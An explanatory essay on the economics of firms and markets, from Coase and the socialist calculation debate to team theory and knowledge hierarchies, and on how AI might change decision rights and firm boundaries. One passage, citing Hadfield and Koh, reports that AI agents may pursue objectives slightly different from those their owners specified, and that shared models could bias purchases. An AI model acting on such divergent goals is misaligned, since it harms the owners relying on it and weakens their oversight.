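# How AI could change the way firms and markets coordinate work, and what economics cannot yet explain

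## Why firms and markets exist, and how AI enters the question

The economics of organisation studies coordination, or how the decisions and work of many people fit together. In markets, people and companies trade at prices, and nobody directs the whole. In firms, managers give instructions to employees. Government offices coordinate through rules, forms and files. A bakery depends on all three. The owner tells the bakers when to light the ovens, buys flour from an independent mill, and trades under a licence from the local council.

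Artificial intelligence (AI) processes information on a large scale, as markets, firms and bureaucracies do, so it may change how people divide work among them. Most public discussion of AI and the economy is about automation, meaning which tasks a machine can do in place of a person. How work is organised is a separate question. Suppose a chain of bakeries installs software that forecasts each shop's sales. The bakers may go on baking as before, while head office, which now has better forecasts than the shop managers, starts to set each day's quantities. Economists would say that a decision right, the authority to decide how to use an asset or do a task, has moved from the shop managers to head office. Or AI may make outside suppliers so easy to find and check that the chain closes its cake kitchen and buys its cakes. That shifts the firm boundary, the line between what a firm does itself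 and what it buys from others.

Economists have argued for about a century over where that boundary falls and who should decide what. They wrote about people, letters and telephones, but their arguments depend on the cost of getting information to a decision-maker and the cost of using it. AI seems likely to change both.

### Coase on the cost of using a market

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why anyone sets up an organisation to coordinate production if prices can do it by themselves. Economists at the time explained production by prices. If a material fetches more in one use than in another, it moves there. But a worker inside a company changes departments because a manager orders it, whatever the relative prices.

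Coase considered whether people like to work under a boss, but thought the opposite was more common. His own answer was that using markets has a cost. Later economists called this a transaction cost, meaning the cost of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. The bakery's owner, for example, spends hours ringing round mills, haggling and chasing a late delivery. Coase thought the most obvious cost was that of finding out the relevant prices, and he also included the cost of negotiating a separate contract for every exchange.

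A long contract saves some of that effort, but an owner who wants help for a whole year cannot know in January what will need doing in November. The parties can instead agree only on the limits of what the buyer may ask for and leave the details until later. In employment, for example, the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow directions within limits, so one agreement replaces many small ones. Coase called this relationship, in which the buyer directs resources, a firm.

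He then asked why, if organising production inside a firm saves transaction costs, one big firm does not carry on all production. His reasons mostly concerned management. As a firm takes on more tasks, they tend to be more varied and further apart. Each extra task costs more to organise, and managers more often put people and materials to the wrong use. A firm therefore grows until one more task would cost as much to organise inside as to buy on the market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it. Let c(n) be the cost of organising the nth task inside the firm, and m the transaction cost of buying a task instead (leaving aside any difference in the cost of the task itself). The firm expands while c(n) < m and stops where c(n) = m.

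Some invented numbers show the rule at work. Say that buying any task costs the bakery $40 in search, haggling and checking. Organising the first task inside costs $10, and each further task costs $5 more than the one before. The seventh costs $40, so the bakery stops at seven. Now let a new technology arrive:

| What the technology does | Tasks inside the firm |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting point) | 7 |
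| Halves the cost of using the market | 3 |
| Halves the cost of organising inside | 15 |
| Halves both | 7 |

Coase saw this ambiguity in the telephone, which favours larger firms by making distant workers cheaper to direct. But he pointed out in a footnote that most inventions also change the cost of using the market, and that the effect on firm size depends on which cost falls further. AI can lower both costs. Software that vets suppliers and drafts contracts lowers m, while software that schedules staff and condenses reports lowers c(n). We therefore cannot infer whether firms will grow or shrink just from the claim that AI makes coordination cheaper. The rule is hard to test because firms do not record either cost separately in their accounts, but economists have built formal models around it since the 1970s.

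Coase also gave a reason to doubt that people who know more must be in charge. The economist Frank Knight had argued that firms exist because, when the future is uncertain, people with good judgement take charge of others and guarantee their wages. Coase replied that such people can sell their advice instead. By the same reasoning, the head office of the bakery chain could send its forecasts to the shops and let the managers decide.

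### Could one centre plan everything?

Coase remarked that any business owner who arranges the relations between departments is planning, and is doing something that prices could have done. He thought the important difference from state planning was that states impose their plans, while firms arise voluntarily where they are the more efficient method. There was already a long dispute over whether a state could run a whole economy as if it were a single firm. Most of the arguments about whether AI could let one centre make more of the decisions come from that dispute.

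In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. People could still swap consumer goods such as cigars and beer, so those goods could have prices. But the state would own every mine, machine and factory, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices. Planners would therefore have no common unit for adding up costs. Mises gave the example of a proposed railway, which would make transport cheaper but use up labour, iron and coal. A planner with money prices could compare the saving with the expense, but one who knew only the tonnes of material and hours of labour could not tell whether the railway was worth building. Measuring costs in hours of labour would not solve the problem, because two products could each take ten hours while one used twice as much of a scarce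 material.

This argument also applies to private companies. Mises observed that a large enterprise can draw up separate accounts for each of its branches only because markets supply prices for the goods and labour the branches use. A firm that absorbed all its suppliers would therefore start to lose the figures it needs to manage them.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, replied that planners could have prices without private owners. Earlier theorists had shown that a set of simultaneous equations describes the prices at which supply matches demand for every good. Opponents of planning objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice. Lange proposed finding the prices by trial and error instead. A Central Planning Board announces a price for each input. The managers of state enterprises take those prices as fixed, choose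 the cheapest way to produce, and expand until the cost of one more unit equals its price. The Board then raises the price of any good that runs short and lowers the price of any that piles up. Lange held that enough of these corrections would lead to the prices that solve the equations, but he assumed, without proving it, that the process would settle down.

Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. He granted that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic for someone who had all the relevant facts. But no one ever does, because the facts are scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. He had in mind everyday facts, such as an idle machine, spare stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, or a cargo ship with room in its hold. He thought a panel of well-chosen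 experts might have the best scientific knowledge but could not have "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is of use only if the person who has it makes the decision or takes an active part in it.

Statistics do not give planners all the knowledge they need, because officials compile them by lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". That person still needs some idea of conditions elsewhere, and prices provide it. Suppose tin becomes scarce because a source has failed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, users of tin economise, some of them switch to substitutes, and the users of those substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them know what happened to the tin, and they do not need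 to.

Hayek's case is strongest where conditions change quickly. He wrote that economic problems arise only because of change, and that an economy that could follow one plan for years would be far easier to direct. The history of the Soviet bloc does little to settle the debate. Jacek Kochanowicz, who introduced a 1990 edition of Mises, took the failure of those economies as proof that Mises was right. But by his own account they ran on government command and bureaucratic allocation, so Lange's adjustable prices were not tested.

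Lange returned to the subject in a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, saying that if he were writing again, he would put the equations on an electronic computer and have the answer in less than a second. He described the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device that was prone to swings. He admitted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to check the computer's forecasts against the market for consumer goods. But he focused on how fast a computer could solve the equations and did not address Hayek's objection, which was about where the numbers in them come from. Anyone who expects AI to make central planning work has to explain how it would get the facts as well as how it would process them.

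### Knowledge that stays put, and minds that fill up

Some knowledge stays local because it is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot easily write it down or pass it on. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready but would struggle to write instructions that let a novice do the same.

Much of the knowledge Hayek described is not tacit. A shipper could tell anyone that a hold is half empty, but nobody at the centre thinks to ask, and the information will be out of date tomorrow. A sensor and a fast network can report the half-empty hold, but to capture tacit knowledge such as the baker's touch, a system would have to learn from the recorded work of many bakers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI increasingly extracts such know-how in a form that a headquarters can store and copy.

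Even if every fact did reach head office, someone there would have to take them all in. The American social scientist Herbert Simon built his theory of organisations on the limits to how much information a person can take in and reason about, which he called bounded rationality. He held that people "satisfice", meaning that they look until they find an option that is good enough. Economists had generally assumed that people maximise, or find the best of all the options open to them. The bakery's owner satisfices when she tries a few mills and stays with one that is cheap and reliable, without comparing every mill in the country. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) ranks this idea among the contributions that changed the theory of rational behaviour. Simon's book on the subject, *Administrative Behavior*, first appeared in 1947.

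Hayek asked whether knowledge can reach a decision-maker, and Simon asked whether the decision-maker can use it. AI could ease one of these problems without easing the other. A company might record everything its shops do but have nobody who can make sense of the records, or it might have good forecasting software but lack a local fact it needs to make the right decision.

Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, also doubted that costs and incentives are enough to explain organisations. He argued that modern economies are better called "organizational economies" than "market economies", and that economists who explain organisations only through transaction costs, unequal information and self-interest leave out authority, coordination and the way people identify with the organisation they work for. A baker who feels part of the business will mention an odd smell from the oven room even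 though no contract requires it. If Simon was right, economists who ask only how AI changes transaction costs will miss part of its effect on firms. The present disagreement over whether economists already have the tools to study AI partly continues his complaint.

### AI as a way of summarising what people know

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models, above all the language models behind chatbots, belong in the same family as markets and bureaucracies. A language model is a statistical model that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The paper compares its output to a price, an election result or a government statistic. Each is a usable summary of something too complex for anyone to survey. The paper calls these summaries "lossy" because they discard detail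 that nobody can recover from them.

A price alone does not show why it changed. Hayek considered this a strength, and for small adjustments it is. But a manufacturer deciding whether to redesign a product without tin would want to know whether a mine has flooded for a week or closed for good. Prices can also omit costs to people outside the trade, such as the damage from carbon emissions, unless a government adds them through a tax.

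A form records only the information it has boxes for. When a bakery applies for a loan, it can enter last year's income but not the housing estate being built across the road, which may double its business. Such omissions can become serious when officials act on totals compiled from these forms. Farrell and colleagues cite central banks that reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were building up.

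The losses in a model's output are harder to spot than those on a paper form, where an applicant can at least see that a box is missing. As Farrell and colleagues put it, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. Developers train these models to be accurate on average, so the models tend to do best in situations common in the training data and worst in rare or new ones. An applicant with an unusual career may get a fluent letter that would suit someone with an ordinary career.

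A model's summary differs from a price because it gives people information without an incentive to act on it. For Hayek, a price provided both, since anyone who went on using expensive tin had to pay for it. If a chatbot forecasts a flour shortage, a bakery can ignore the forecast at no cost until the price goes up. Language models might therefore take over some of the informing that markets and reports now do, while firms still need prices to give people a reason to act.

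### AI as a party to the transaction

Farrell and colleagues add that people should not view large models primarily as intelligent agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, take nearly the opposite view and expect AI systems to enter the economy as actors. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. An agent told to keep the bakery supplied with flour within a monthly budget would compare mills, place orders and follow up on late ones. Hadfield and Koh quote a more ambitious instruction, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

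Later developments support this view in one respect. Farrell and colleagues likened language models to library catalogues in March 2025, but AI agents now do things that no catalogue does, whatever they lack compared with a person. In May 2025, OpenAI released Codex, an agent that carries out multi-step software engineering tasks, and agents have become much more capable since.

Developers build AI systems to pursue objectives, much as economic theory assumes that people do, but Hadfield and Koh do not conclude that economists can simply substitute AI systems for the people in their models. A developer cannot specify the right objective for every situation, just as a contract cannot cover every event, and the trained system may pursue a slightly different objective from the one specified. Hadfield and Koh cite mixed evidence about behaviour. In one experiment, language models chose much as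 a textbook economic agent would, but another study challenges the idea that the models have stable preferences.

The choice between these descriptions affects what a theory of the firm has to explain. If AI is a social technology, it changes the costs in Coase's comparison, c(n) and m, but people still hold decision rights, sign contracts and run out of attention. If AI systems are agents, the parties themselves change. Hadfield and Koh suggest that human traits seem to limit how large firms grow, since people communicate slowly and most would rather not work. Artificial agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers may be able to build them without a tendency to shirk. In that case c(n) might barely rise as a firm grew, and Coase's explanation of why one firm does not do everything would be much weaker. This depends on the agents pursuing what their owners want. If they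 do not, the firm has to pay for a new kind of supervision.

AI agents could also make prices less informative. The price of tin is informative because it reflects what many separate users want. Agents that buy on people's behalf may get those wants slightly wrong. Hadfield and Koh point out that prices stay reliable if each buyer is small relative to the market and the errors are independent and average out to zero. But agents that share one underlying model could err in the same direction, for instance by favouring a particular marketplace, and prices would then partly reflect that bias.

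Both descriptions can apply to the same system. The model that summarizes the bakery chain's sales reports can also order its flour. A manager who reads the summaries still makes the decision, though a summary may leave out something relevant, such as Saturday's street fair. Once the model places orders itself, someone has given it a decision right, and the firm has to settle how far that right extends and who is responsible for a bad order.

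## Economic models of the firm before AI, 1972 to 2006

Coase explained why firms exist by the cost of using markets, but he said little about why some purchases cost much more to arrange than others. A bakery can buy salt from strangers for years without a dispute, yet have frequent disputes with the only mill that grinds its special flour. From the 1970s, economists built formal models to explain this difference and how firms work internally.

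Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, divide this work into two types of model. Incentive models deal with people whose aims differ. Information models, which economists have developed less, deal with people who may all want the same thing but need time to read, talk and think. Every model rests on some human trait, such as a readiness to break promises or a limit on how fast someone can read. AI systems may lack that trait or have it to a different degree, so it matters which trait a model depends on.

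### When people want different things

Oliver Williamson, in articles and books published between 1971 and 1985, traced the trouble with markets to specialised investments. Suppose a mill pays $100,000 for a machine that grinds a rare grain for one bakery, and could resell it for only $20,000. Before buying, the mill can refuse any deal that does not cover the full $100,000. Afterwards the bakery can demand a discount, and the mill does better to accept anything above $20,000 than to resell the machine. Economists call this hold-up. A mill owner who expects it may never buy the machine, and if she does, the two sides may spend much of the $80,000 at stake on haggling and lawyers.

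Williamson argued that the problem arises only when several conditions hold at once. One is opportunism, by which he meant self-interest that extends to deceit and broken promises. If people kept to the spirit of their agreements, a promise to be fair would protect the mill. Another is bounded rationality, since people who could foresee everything would write a contract that covered everything. The machine must also be specialized, because if it could grind ordinary flour too, the mill could find another customer. When all these conditions hold, the bakery may do better to buy the mill, so that a manager can settle disputes by giving an instruction.

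After a firm buys the mill, the former owner, now head of a division, can still exaggerate the mill's costs to get a bigger budget. In *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, Gibbons (2019) highlights Williamson's 1973 statement that markets and internal organisation fail for largely the same reasons. Gibbons thinks this threatens the method behind decades of tests of the theory. Researchers usually check whether firms bring in-house the transactions that would go badly in a market. If the same transactions would also go badly in-house, it is unclear what the theory predicts.

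Bengt Holmström's 1982 paper *Moral Hazard in Teams* explains why a team may work too little even if nobody lies or breaks a promise. The problem can arise whenever people would rather not work hard and nobody can tell from their joint product who slacked. Suppose four bakers own a bakery together. An extra hour of work from any of them brings in $40, and each values an hour of rest at $25, so all four extra hours are worth working. But if the bakers split the takings equally, each would get only $10 of the $40 from their own extra hour, so they go home instead.

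Changing how the bakers divide the money does not help. When all four work the extra hour, they take $160. If one slacks, they take $120, and since they cannot tell who it was, the sharing rule can depend only on the total. To deter everyone from slacking, the rule would have to pay each baker at least $25 less when takings are $120 than when they are $160. The four would then receive at most $60 of the $120 between them, so the rule could not share out all the takings. Holmström proved a general version of this result.

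Holmström's remedy was to bring in an outsider who can withhold money from the team. An owner promises each baker $40 if takings reach $160 and nothing if they fall short. Slacking now saves a baker $25 but costs her $40. The owner does not need to watch anyone work, although monitoring had been the usual explanation for why firms have bosses. The scheme is fragile because if one baker falls ill, none of them is paid and the owner keeps the $120 in takings. Without such an owner, the incentive to slack grows with the team, because each of n partners receives only 1/n of what she adds. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) still cites Holmström's paper for the claim that private aims do more damage in larger organisations.

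In papers published in 1986 and 1990, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore based their model of ownership on incomplete contracts. An incomplete contract does not cover every possible event, so someone must have the right to decide what happens in the cases it leaves out. They defined the owner of an asset as the person with that right.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply the model to a chain of cafés. The parties first settle who owns what. Each then invests in ways that no contract can specify, as when a local manager learns the neighbourhood's tastes. Finally, they bargain over the earnings, and what each party can demand depends on what that party would earn if the talks failed.

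Suppose learning local tastes takes effort that the manager values at $60,000 and adds $100,000 to the café's profit, and that she and headquarters split evenly whatever they gain by agreeing. If headquarters owns the café, her knowledge earns her nothing without its consent. She can expect only $50,000, which is less than her effort is worth, so she doesn't make it. If she owns the café, her knowledge could earn her an extra $40,000 even if she left the chain. She then gets that $40,000 plus half of the remaining $60,000, for a total of $70,000, so the effort is worthwhile. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version, with a headquarters and two managers, half the weight in a manager's incentive falls on what her investment would earn if she had to work alone, which depends heavily on whether she owns assets such as the ovens.

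Headquarters invests too, for example in the brand, and it has less reason to do so if the manager owns the café. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose investment matters more. This was an advance on Williamson, because the same model now explained both the benefit and the drawback of buying a supplier. The model holds even if nobody lies or shirks, as long as people cannot write a contract covering every contingency and will not invest unless they expect a return. Their know-how must also stay with them. Otherwise, headquarters could buy the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood as it buys an oven, and own both.

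In *Four Formal(izable) Theories of the Firm?*, a 2005 survey, Gibbons separated these theories, which economists often blur together. He called Williamson's account of haggling after an investment a "rent-seeking" theory, and the Grossman, Hart and Moore account of investment before the bargaining a "property-rights" theory. A third, the "incentive-system" theory, comes from later work by Holmström and Paul Milgrom and treats ownership as one tool alongside pay and job design. A baker who keeps all his takings but rents the oven will wear it out, so strong rewards for sales work best when the baker owns the oven. An employee on a fixed wage has less reason to abuse the employer's oven. The fourth is an "adaptation" theory, in which a boss's authority lets the firm respond to events that no contract could cover. This is close to Coase's account of employment. In all four theories, how people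 organise matters because their interests diverge.

### When people can take in only so much

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) assumes that everyone on a team wants the same outcome, but each member sees only part of the situation. Formally, the world is in some state x. Member i observes a signal yᵢ, which depends on x, and follows a rule that turns the signal into an action aᵢ. The team receives a payoff ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ). Economists first hold fixed who observes what and find the rules that give the highest average payoff. Then they change who observes what and calculate how much that payoff rises.

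Suppose a shop manager can see each morning whether a street fair will make the day busy, and a baker across town has to decide how much to bake. Fairs happen one day in five. Baking the normal amount on a fair day loses $100 of sales, and a phone call takes $10 worth of their time. If they never talk, the bakery loses $20 a day on average. If they talk every morning, it spends $10 a day. If the manager calls only when there is a fair, the average cost falls to $2 a day, because the baker can take no call to mean a normal day. Marschak and Radner analysed such rules, known as management by exception.

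Because team members share a goal, better information can never hurt them. At worst, whoever receives it can ignore it and act as before. The mill and the bakery have no such guarantee, because one side may use what it learns against the other.

Later economists used the theory to study how firms should group and check their work. Jacques Crémer showed in 1980 that a firm should put units in the same division if the dealings between them are hard to predict, so that only predictable dealings run between divisions. Andrea Prat showed in 2002 that a team should hire people who see the world alike if their actions have to match, as in an army. A team searching for something new should hire people who see the world differently, so that they do not all make the same mistake.

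Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of approving projects. Suppose two managers, judging independently, would each approve 80% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones. If either can launch an idea alone, 96% of good ideas and 51% of bad ones go ahead. If both must agree, the figures drop to 64% and 9%. Garicano and Prat use this result to explain why established firms with a reputation to lose put new products through many stages of approval and innovate less as a result.

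Team theory has a serious gap, however. Economists can use Marschak and Radner's method to calculate what an arrangement for sharing information is worth, but they have to assume what it costs, as with the $10 cost of a call in the street fair example.

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, included the cost of processing information in his model by treating managers as processors with limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many managers it uses and by the delay between the arrival of information and the decision. His model covers any job that people can divide among themselves before combining the results, such as adding up sales or finding the best of many projects. In each step, a manager reads one item and updates a running summary. Sending the summary to a colleague takes no time, but the colleague needs one step to read it.

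A single manager with 1,024 reports therefore needs 1,024 steps. Now let 32 managers take 32 reports each. After 32 steps each of them has one summary. Half the managers pass theirs to the other half, who read them in a single step, which leaves 16 summaries. Further steps reduce these to eight, four, two and one. That is five steps of combining, so the answer arrives after 37. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give Radner's formula for N items and P managers:

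delay = N/P + log₂P

It holds in this form when P is a power of two that divides N evenly. Each summary that one manager passes to another also adds a step of work, so the total work is N + P − 1 steps. For 1,024 reports the two formulas give:

| Managers | Steps until the answer | Steps of work in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 37 | 1,055 |
| 128 | 15 | 1,151 |
| 512 | 11 | 1,535 |
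| 1,024 | 11 | 2,047 |

The first 31 extra managers cut the delay by 96% and add only 3% to the work. Going from 512 managers to 1,024 saves no time, because the combining has to happen in sequence however many people are available. Meagher and Van Zandt (1998), in *Managerial costs for one-shot decentralized information processing*, argued that cost should be measured by the time managers are busy, as in the last column, rather than by the number of managers, as Radner had measured it. They found that Radner's conditions for an efficient network hold under both measures.

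The model also bears on returns to scale, meaning how output changes when all inputs grow in the same proportion. Doubling both the reports and the managers increases the time to reach an answer from 37 steps to 38, and each further doubling adds another step. Whether this small delay matters depends on what the answer is used for. Radner and Van Zandt (1992), in *Information Processing in Firms and Returns to Scale*, put this kind of network into a model of decision-making and found that returns could range from increasing to sharply decreasing, depending on how closely the data were correlated and how large the loss from a wrong decision was.

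In Radner's fastest organisation, everyone reads raw reports, including the person at the top, who has five direct subordinates of five different ranks. More familiar structures are slower. If 32 clerks each summarise 32 reports and a boss reads the 32 summaries, the job takes 64 steps. A pyramid in which every boss has two subordinates and only the bottom row reads reports takes 42 steps and needs 63 people.

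Few companies seem to use Radner's design. Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, cites Radner's remark that the telephone company AT&T called it "skip-level reporting" but that the practice did not seem widespread. Human error does not explain why, because Radner's design still led to better choices than a flat or a balanced hierarchy when Schulte and Grüner gave each manager a fixed chance of picking the worse of two options. Cukrowski suggested that managers may judge projects by different objectives, in which case Radner's design is no longer always the best.

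Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont (1994) got a more familiar organisation chart by modelling a firm that keeps receiving new batches of information and wants to process as many as possible. Garicano and Prat show the difference with what amounts to a batch of four reports. In Radner's arrangement, two managers read two reports each, and one of them then reads the other's summary. The answer takes three steps, but that manager is busy for all three, so the firm can start a new batch only every third step. If the two managers instead pass their summaries to a third person who only reads summaries, each answer takes four steps, but a new batch can start every second step. Specialised bosses therefore make sense in a firm that cares more about how many batches it processes than how quickly it finishes each one.

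This result also depends on the same people handling every batch in the same way. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, reports that if a firm can assign different managers to different batches, the efficient network is not even a hierarchy.

Van Zandt also offered a reason to decentralise that does not depend on tacit knowledge or on the cost of sending messages. If a chain divides its flour among 1,024 shops, calculating the allocation takes time even when its processors can share all their data for free. If one central office works out the whole allocation, it acts on data 14 periods old. If the office only divides the flour among 32 regions, and each region divides its share among 32 shops, the regional decisions use data nine periods old. This requires about 4% more calculation, and the central decision uses data 18 periods old. Unlike Hayek's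 planners, the central office in Van Zandt's model has all the data, but it takes too long to process it. The faster conditions change, the smaller the best size for a firm with salaried managers.

### Who learns what, and who asks whom

Managers answer questions as well as summarising reports. Luis Garicano (2000) modelled the firm as a knowledge hierarchy, in which workers solve the common problems and pass the hard ones up to experts. The hierarchy is a response to human limits, since learning takes effort and experts have limited time.

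Each worker takes on one job per period, and each job comes with a problem. Rank the problems from most to least common, and let F be the share that workers have learned to solve. A worker then sends a question upwards in a fraction 1 − F of all jobs. Each question takes up a fraction h of the expert's period, even if she turns out not to know the answer, because she has to understand the problem first. With n workers, questions take n × (1 − F) × h of her time. She has one period to give, so n(1 − F)h = 1, and therefore

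n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

Here n is the span of control, the number of people that one manager directs. If a question takes a quarter of a period (h = 0.25) and workers can solve 80% of problems, the span is 20, because twenty workers ask four questions, which fill the manager's time. If the workers learn to solve 90%, their success rate rises by only an eighth, but each asks half as many questions, so the span doubles to 40.

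The hierarchy is worthwhile because the expert uses what she learns on many workers' problems. Someone working alone learns to solve a kind of problem only if it comes up often enough to justify the effort. An expert with 20 workers also meets their problems, so she can justify learning to solve problems that are 20 times rarer, but she produces nothing herself. Suppose that 21 people working alone would each learn to solve 90% of their problems, finishing 18.9 jobs between them. If one of them becomes an expert who can solve 98%, the other 20 finish 19.6 jobs, and they need to know how to solve only 80% themselves. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described a similar role in 1924, saying that routine matters never reached him and that he spent his time on exceptions.

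Information technology can change this arrangement by lowering the cost of acquiring knowledge, as a database or a good manual does, or by lowering the cost of asking experts, as a telephone or a video call does. Suppose a bakery chain's oven expert costs $120 an hour and spends fifteen minutes on each question, so that a question costs $30. Training a worker to fix one more kind of oven fault costs $200 a year. Training then saves money on faults that a worker meets at least seven times a year, and the expert deals with the rest. If a better manual halves the cost of training, training saves money on faults that come up at least four times a year, so workers handle more on their own. If video calls halve the cost of a question instead, training saves money only on faults that come up at least 14 times a year, so workers learn less and ask the expert more often.

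Workers thus gain autonomy when knowledge becomes easier to acquire and lose it when communication becomes easier. Garicano and Prat point out that this contradicts the common view that all information technology flattens firms and shifts decisions to lower levels. Economists later tested the prediction with data on the computers firms had installed.

Which change has taken place cannot be inferred from a manager's span of control alone. In the example with a span of 20, halving h would double the span if workers knew as much as before. But a lower h also gives them less reason to learn. If the share of problems they can solve falls from 80% to 70%, the span rises only to about 27. If it falls to 60%, the span is back at 20, although workers ask for help twice as often.

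Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg (2006) extended the model to a whole labour market in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*. People differ in skill and choose whether to work alone, work under an expert or become one. The best experts work with the better workers, because the experts' time is too valuable to spend on questions that almost anyone could answer. Less skilled people learn less, and earn less relative to others, than they would if everyone worked alone. The kind of technology matters here too, because easier access to knowledge and easier communication have opposite effects on wage inequality. Easier communication, for example, narrows the pay gaps among production workers, who all rely more on experts, but widens the gap between them and the experts.

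Experts such as doctors and lawyers can sell their knowledge on the market without a firm. Garicano's hierarchy is useful when people cannot tell in advance what kind of problem they have, and so do not know which specialist to hire. A worker tries to solve each problem first and passes the ones he cannot solve to someone who knows more.

### What each kind of model leaves out

Incentive models usually take the organisation chart as given. Economists fix who does which job and what each person can observe, then look for the best contract or owner. Hardly anyone in these models runs short of time to read or think. The café manager, for example, cannot describe local tastes in a contract, but she can calculate exactly what she will get from bargaining over them later. Economists can therefore learn little from these models about how many shops a head office can oversee or how many layers of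 management it needs. Most of the models' conclusions would stay the same if someone at head office could read a thousand times faster.

Information models have the opposite weakness, because they assume that everyone works towards the firm's goals. Radner's managers don't slant summaries to make themselves look good. Garicano's workers don't pass easy problems up to experts out of laziness, and his experts don't withhold knowledge to protect their jobs. Gibbons, in the 2019 essay, contrasts Herbert Simon, who asked how organisations can be more rational than their members, with the political scientist James March, who asked why they are often less so. March answered that a firm is a coalition of people with conflicting goals, who use information to get their way. Gibbons thinks organisations can be both more and less rational than their members, but if he had to choose, he would find March's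 question more useful for understanding real organisations.

Information models also have trouble explaining the firm boundary because they contain no conflict. Radner's arithmetic would be the same if the 32 managers were 32 firms that sold each other summaries. In some of these models, a firm has no reason to stop growing. John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom (1991) model managers who have limited time to study the costs of the shops they supply. Van Zandt shows that any two firms in this model can gain by merging, with one becoming a subsidiary of the other, unless economists restrict the shape of the hierarchy.

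Some economists have since combined dispersed information and conflicting interests in one model. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008), by Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek, two division managers each know their own local conditions and care more about their own division's profit than about the other's. Their decisions should suit those conditions but also fit together. Leaving the decisions with the managers can be better than giving them to headquarters, even when coordination is extremely important, as long as the managers are not too biased towards their own divisions. Headquarters has to rely on what the managers tell it, and each will exaggerate to get decisions that favour his own division. If the managers make the decisions themselves, one who misleads the other risks a mismatch that hurts them both. A greater need for coordination therefore makes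 the managers more honest with each other and less honest with headquarters.

Even in this model, headquarters gets poor information only because the managers slant their reports, since reading those reports takes no time or effort, however many there are.

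## What computers and networks did to firms, 1987 to 2020

Firms began buying computers, and later linked them into networks, long before AI agents existed. Computers made it cheaper to store, send and analyse information, as AI now does, and economists have had decades to study the results. No other technology so similar to AI has as long a record. But a firm can simultaneously open more shops, buy more from outside suppliers and take decisions away from its shop managers, so studies that measure different changes can seem to disagree.

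### The forecast that markets would gain

*Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986) predicted that computers would move work out of firms. The paper, whose full version appeared in 1987, compared markets with hierarchies, in which managers direct the work. Markets have lower production costs, because an outside supplier can spread the cost of its equipment over many buyers, but higher coordination costs, a term that covers both transaction costs and the cost of managing work inside a firm.

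Suppose a bakery can make a batch of cakes for $100, plus $10 of a manager's time. An outside kitchen charges $90, but finding and checking it costs $25. The bakery makes the cakes itself, for $110 instead of $115. If computers halve both coordination costs, making the cakes costs $105 and buying them costs $102.50, so the bakery buys. In the earlier example of Coase's rule, the firm stayed the same size when both costs halved. Here the bakery switches because the kitchen still charges $10 less, while the extra cost of coordinating with it falls from $15 to $7.50.

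Markets do worst with goods that are hard to describe or that the seller customises for one buyer. Malone and colleagues expected electronic product descriptions and flexible machinery to ease both problems. Where these problems remained, they thought firms would use networks to work more closely with a single partner.

Their most striking example was air travel. After airlines introduced computerised reservation systems, travel agents' share of bookings rose from 35% to 70%, taking bookings from the airlines' own sales departments. But a seat on a flight is standardised and easy to describe, so it is the kind of product their argument fits best.

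Malone later helped test the forecast. Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1994), in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, compared investment in information technology (IT) across US industries with four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. They found that average firm size fell after an industry invested in IT, and that the fall was largest two to three years later.

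This result fits the forecast but does not prove it. Average firm size can fall because firms buy more from outside, because machines replace employees, or because many small firms enter the industry. Measuring sales as well as employees helps separate these explanations, since a firm can replace people with machines without selling less. But industry averages cannot show whether the firms that bought computers were the ones that shrank.

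### Tools that inform and tools that connect

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) argues that economists should not treat all computing as one technology. In Garicano's knowledge hierarchy, easier access to knowledge gives workers more autonomy, while easier communication gives them less. Nurses, for example, can now diagnose many complaints that used to require a doctor. Ambassadors once had the authority to decide on war and peace because they could not easily consult their governments, but better communications have since reduced many of them to spokespeople.

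The researchers tested this on about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers set their own pace and divided up tasks themselves, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager. A market research company supplied data on the technology each firm used.

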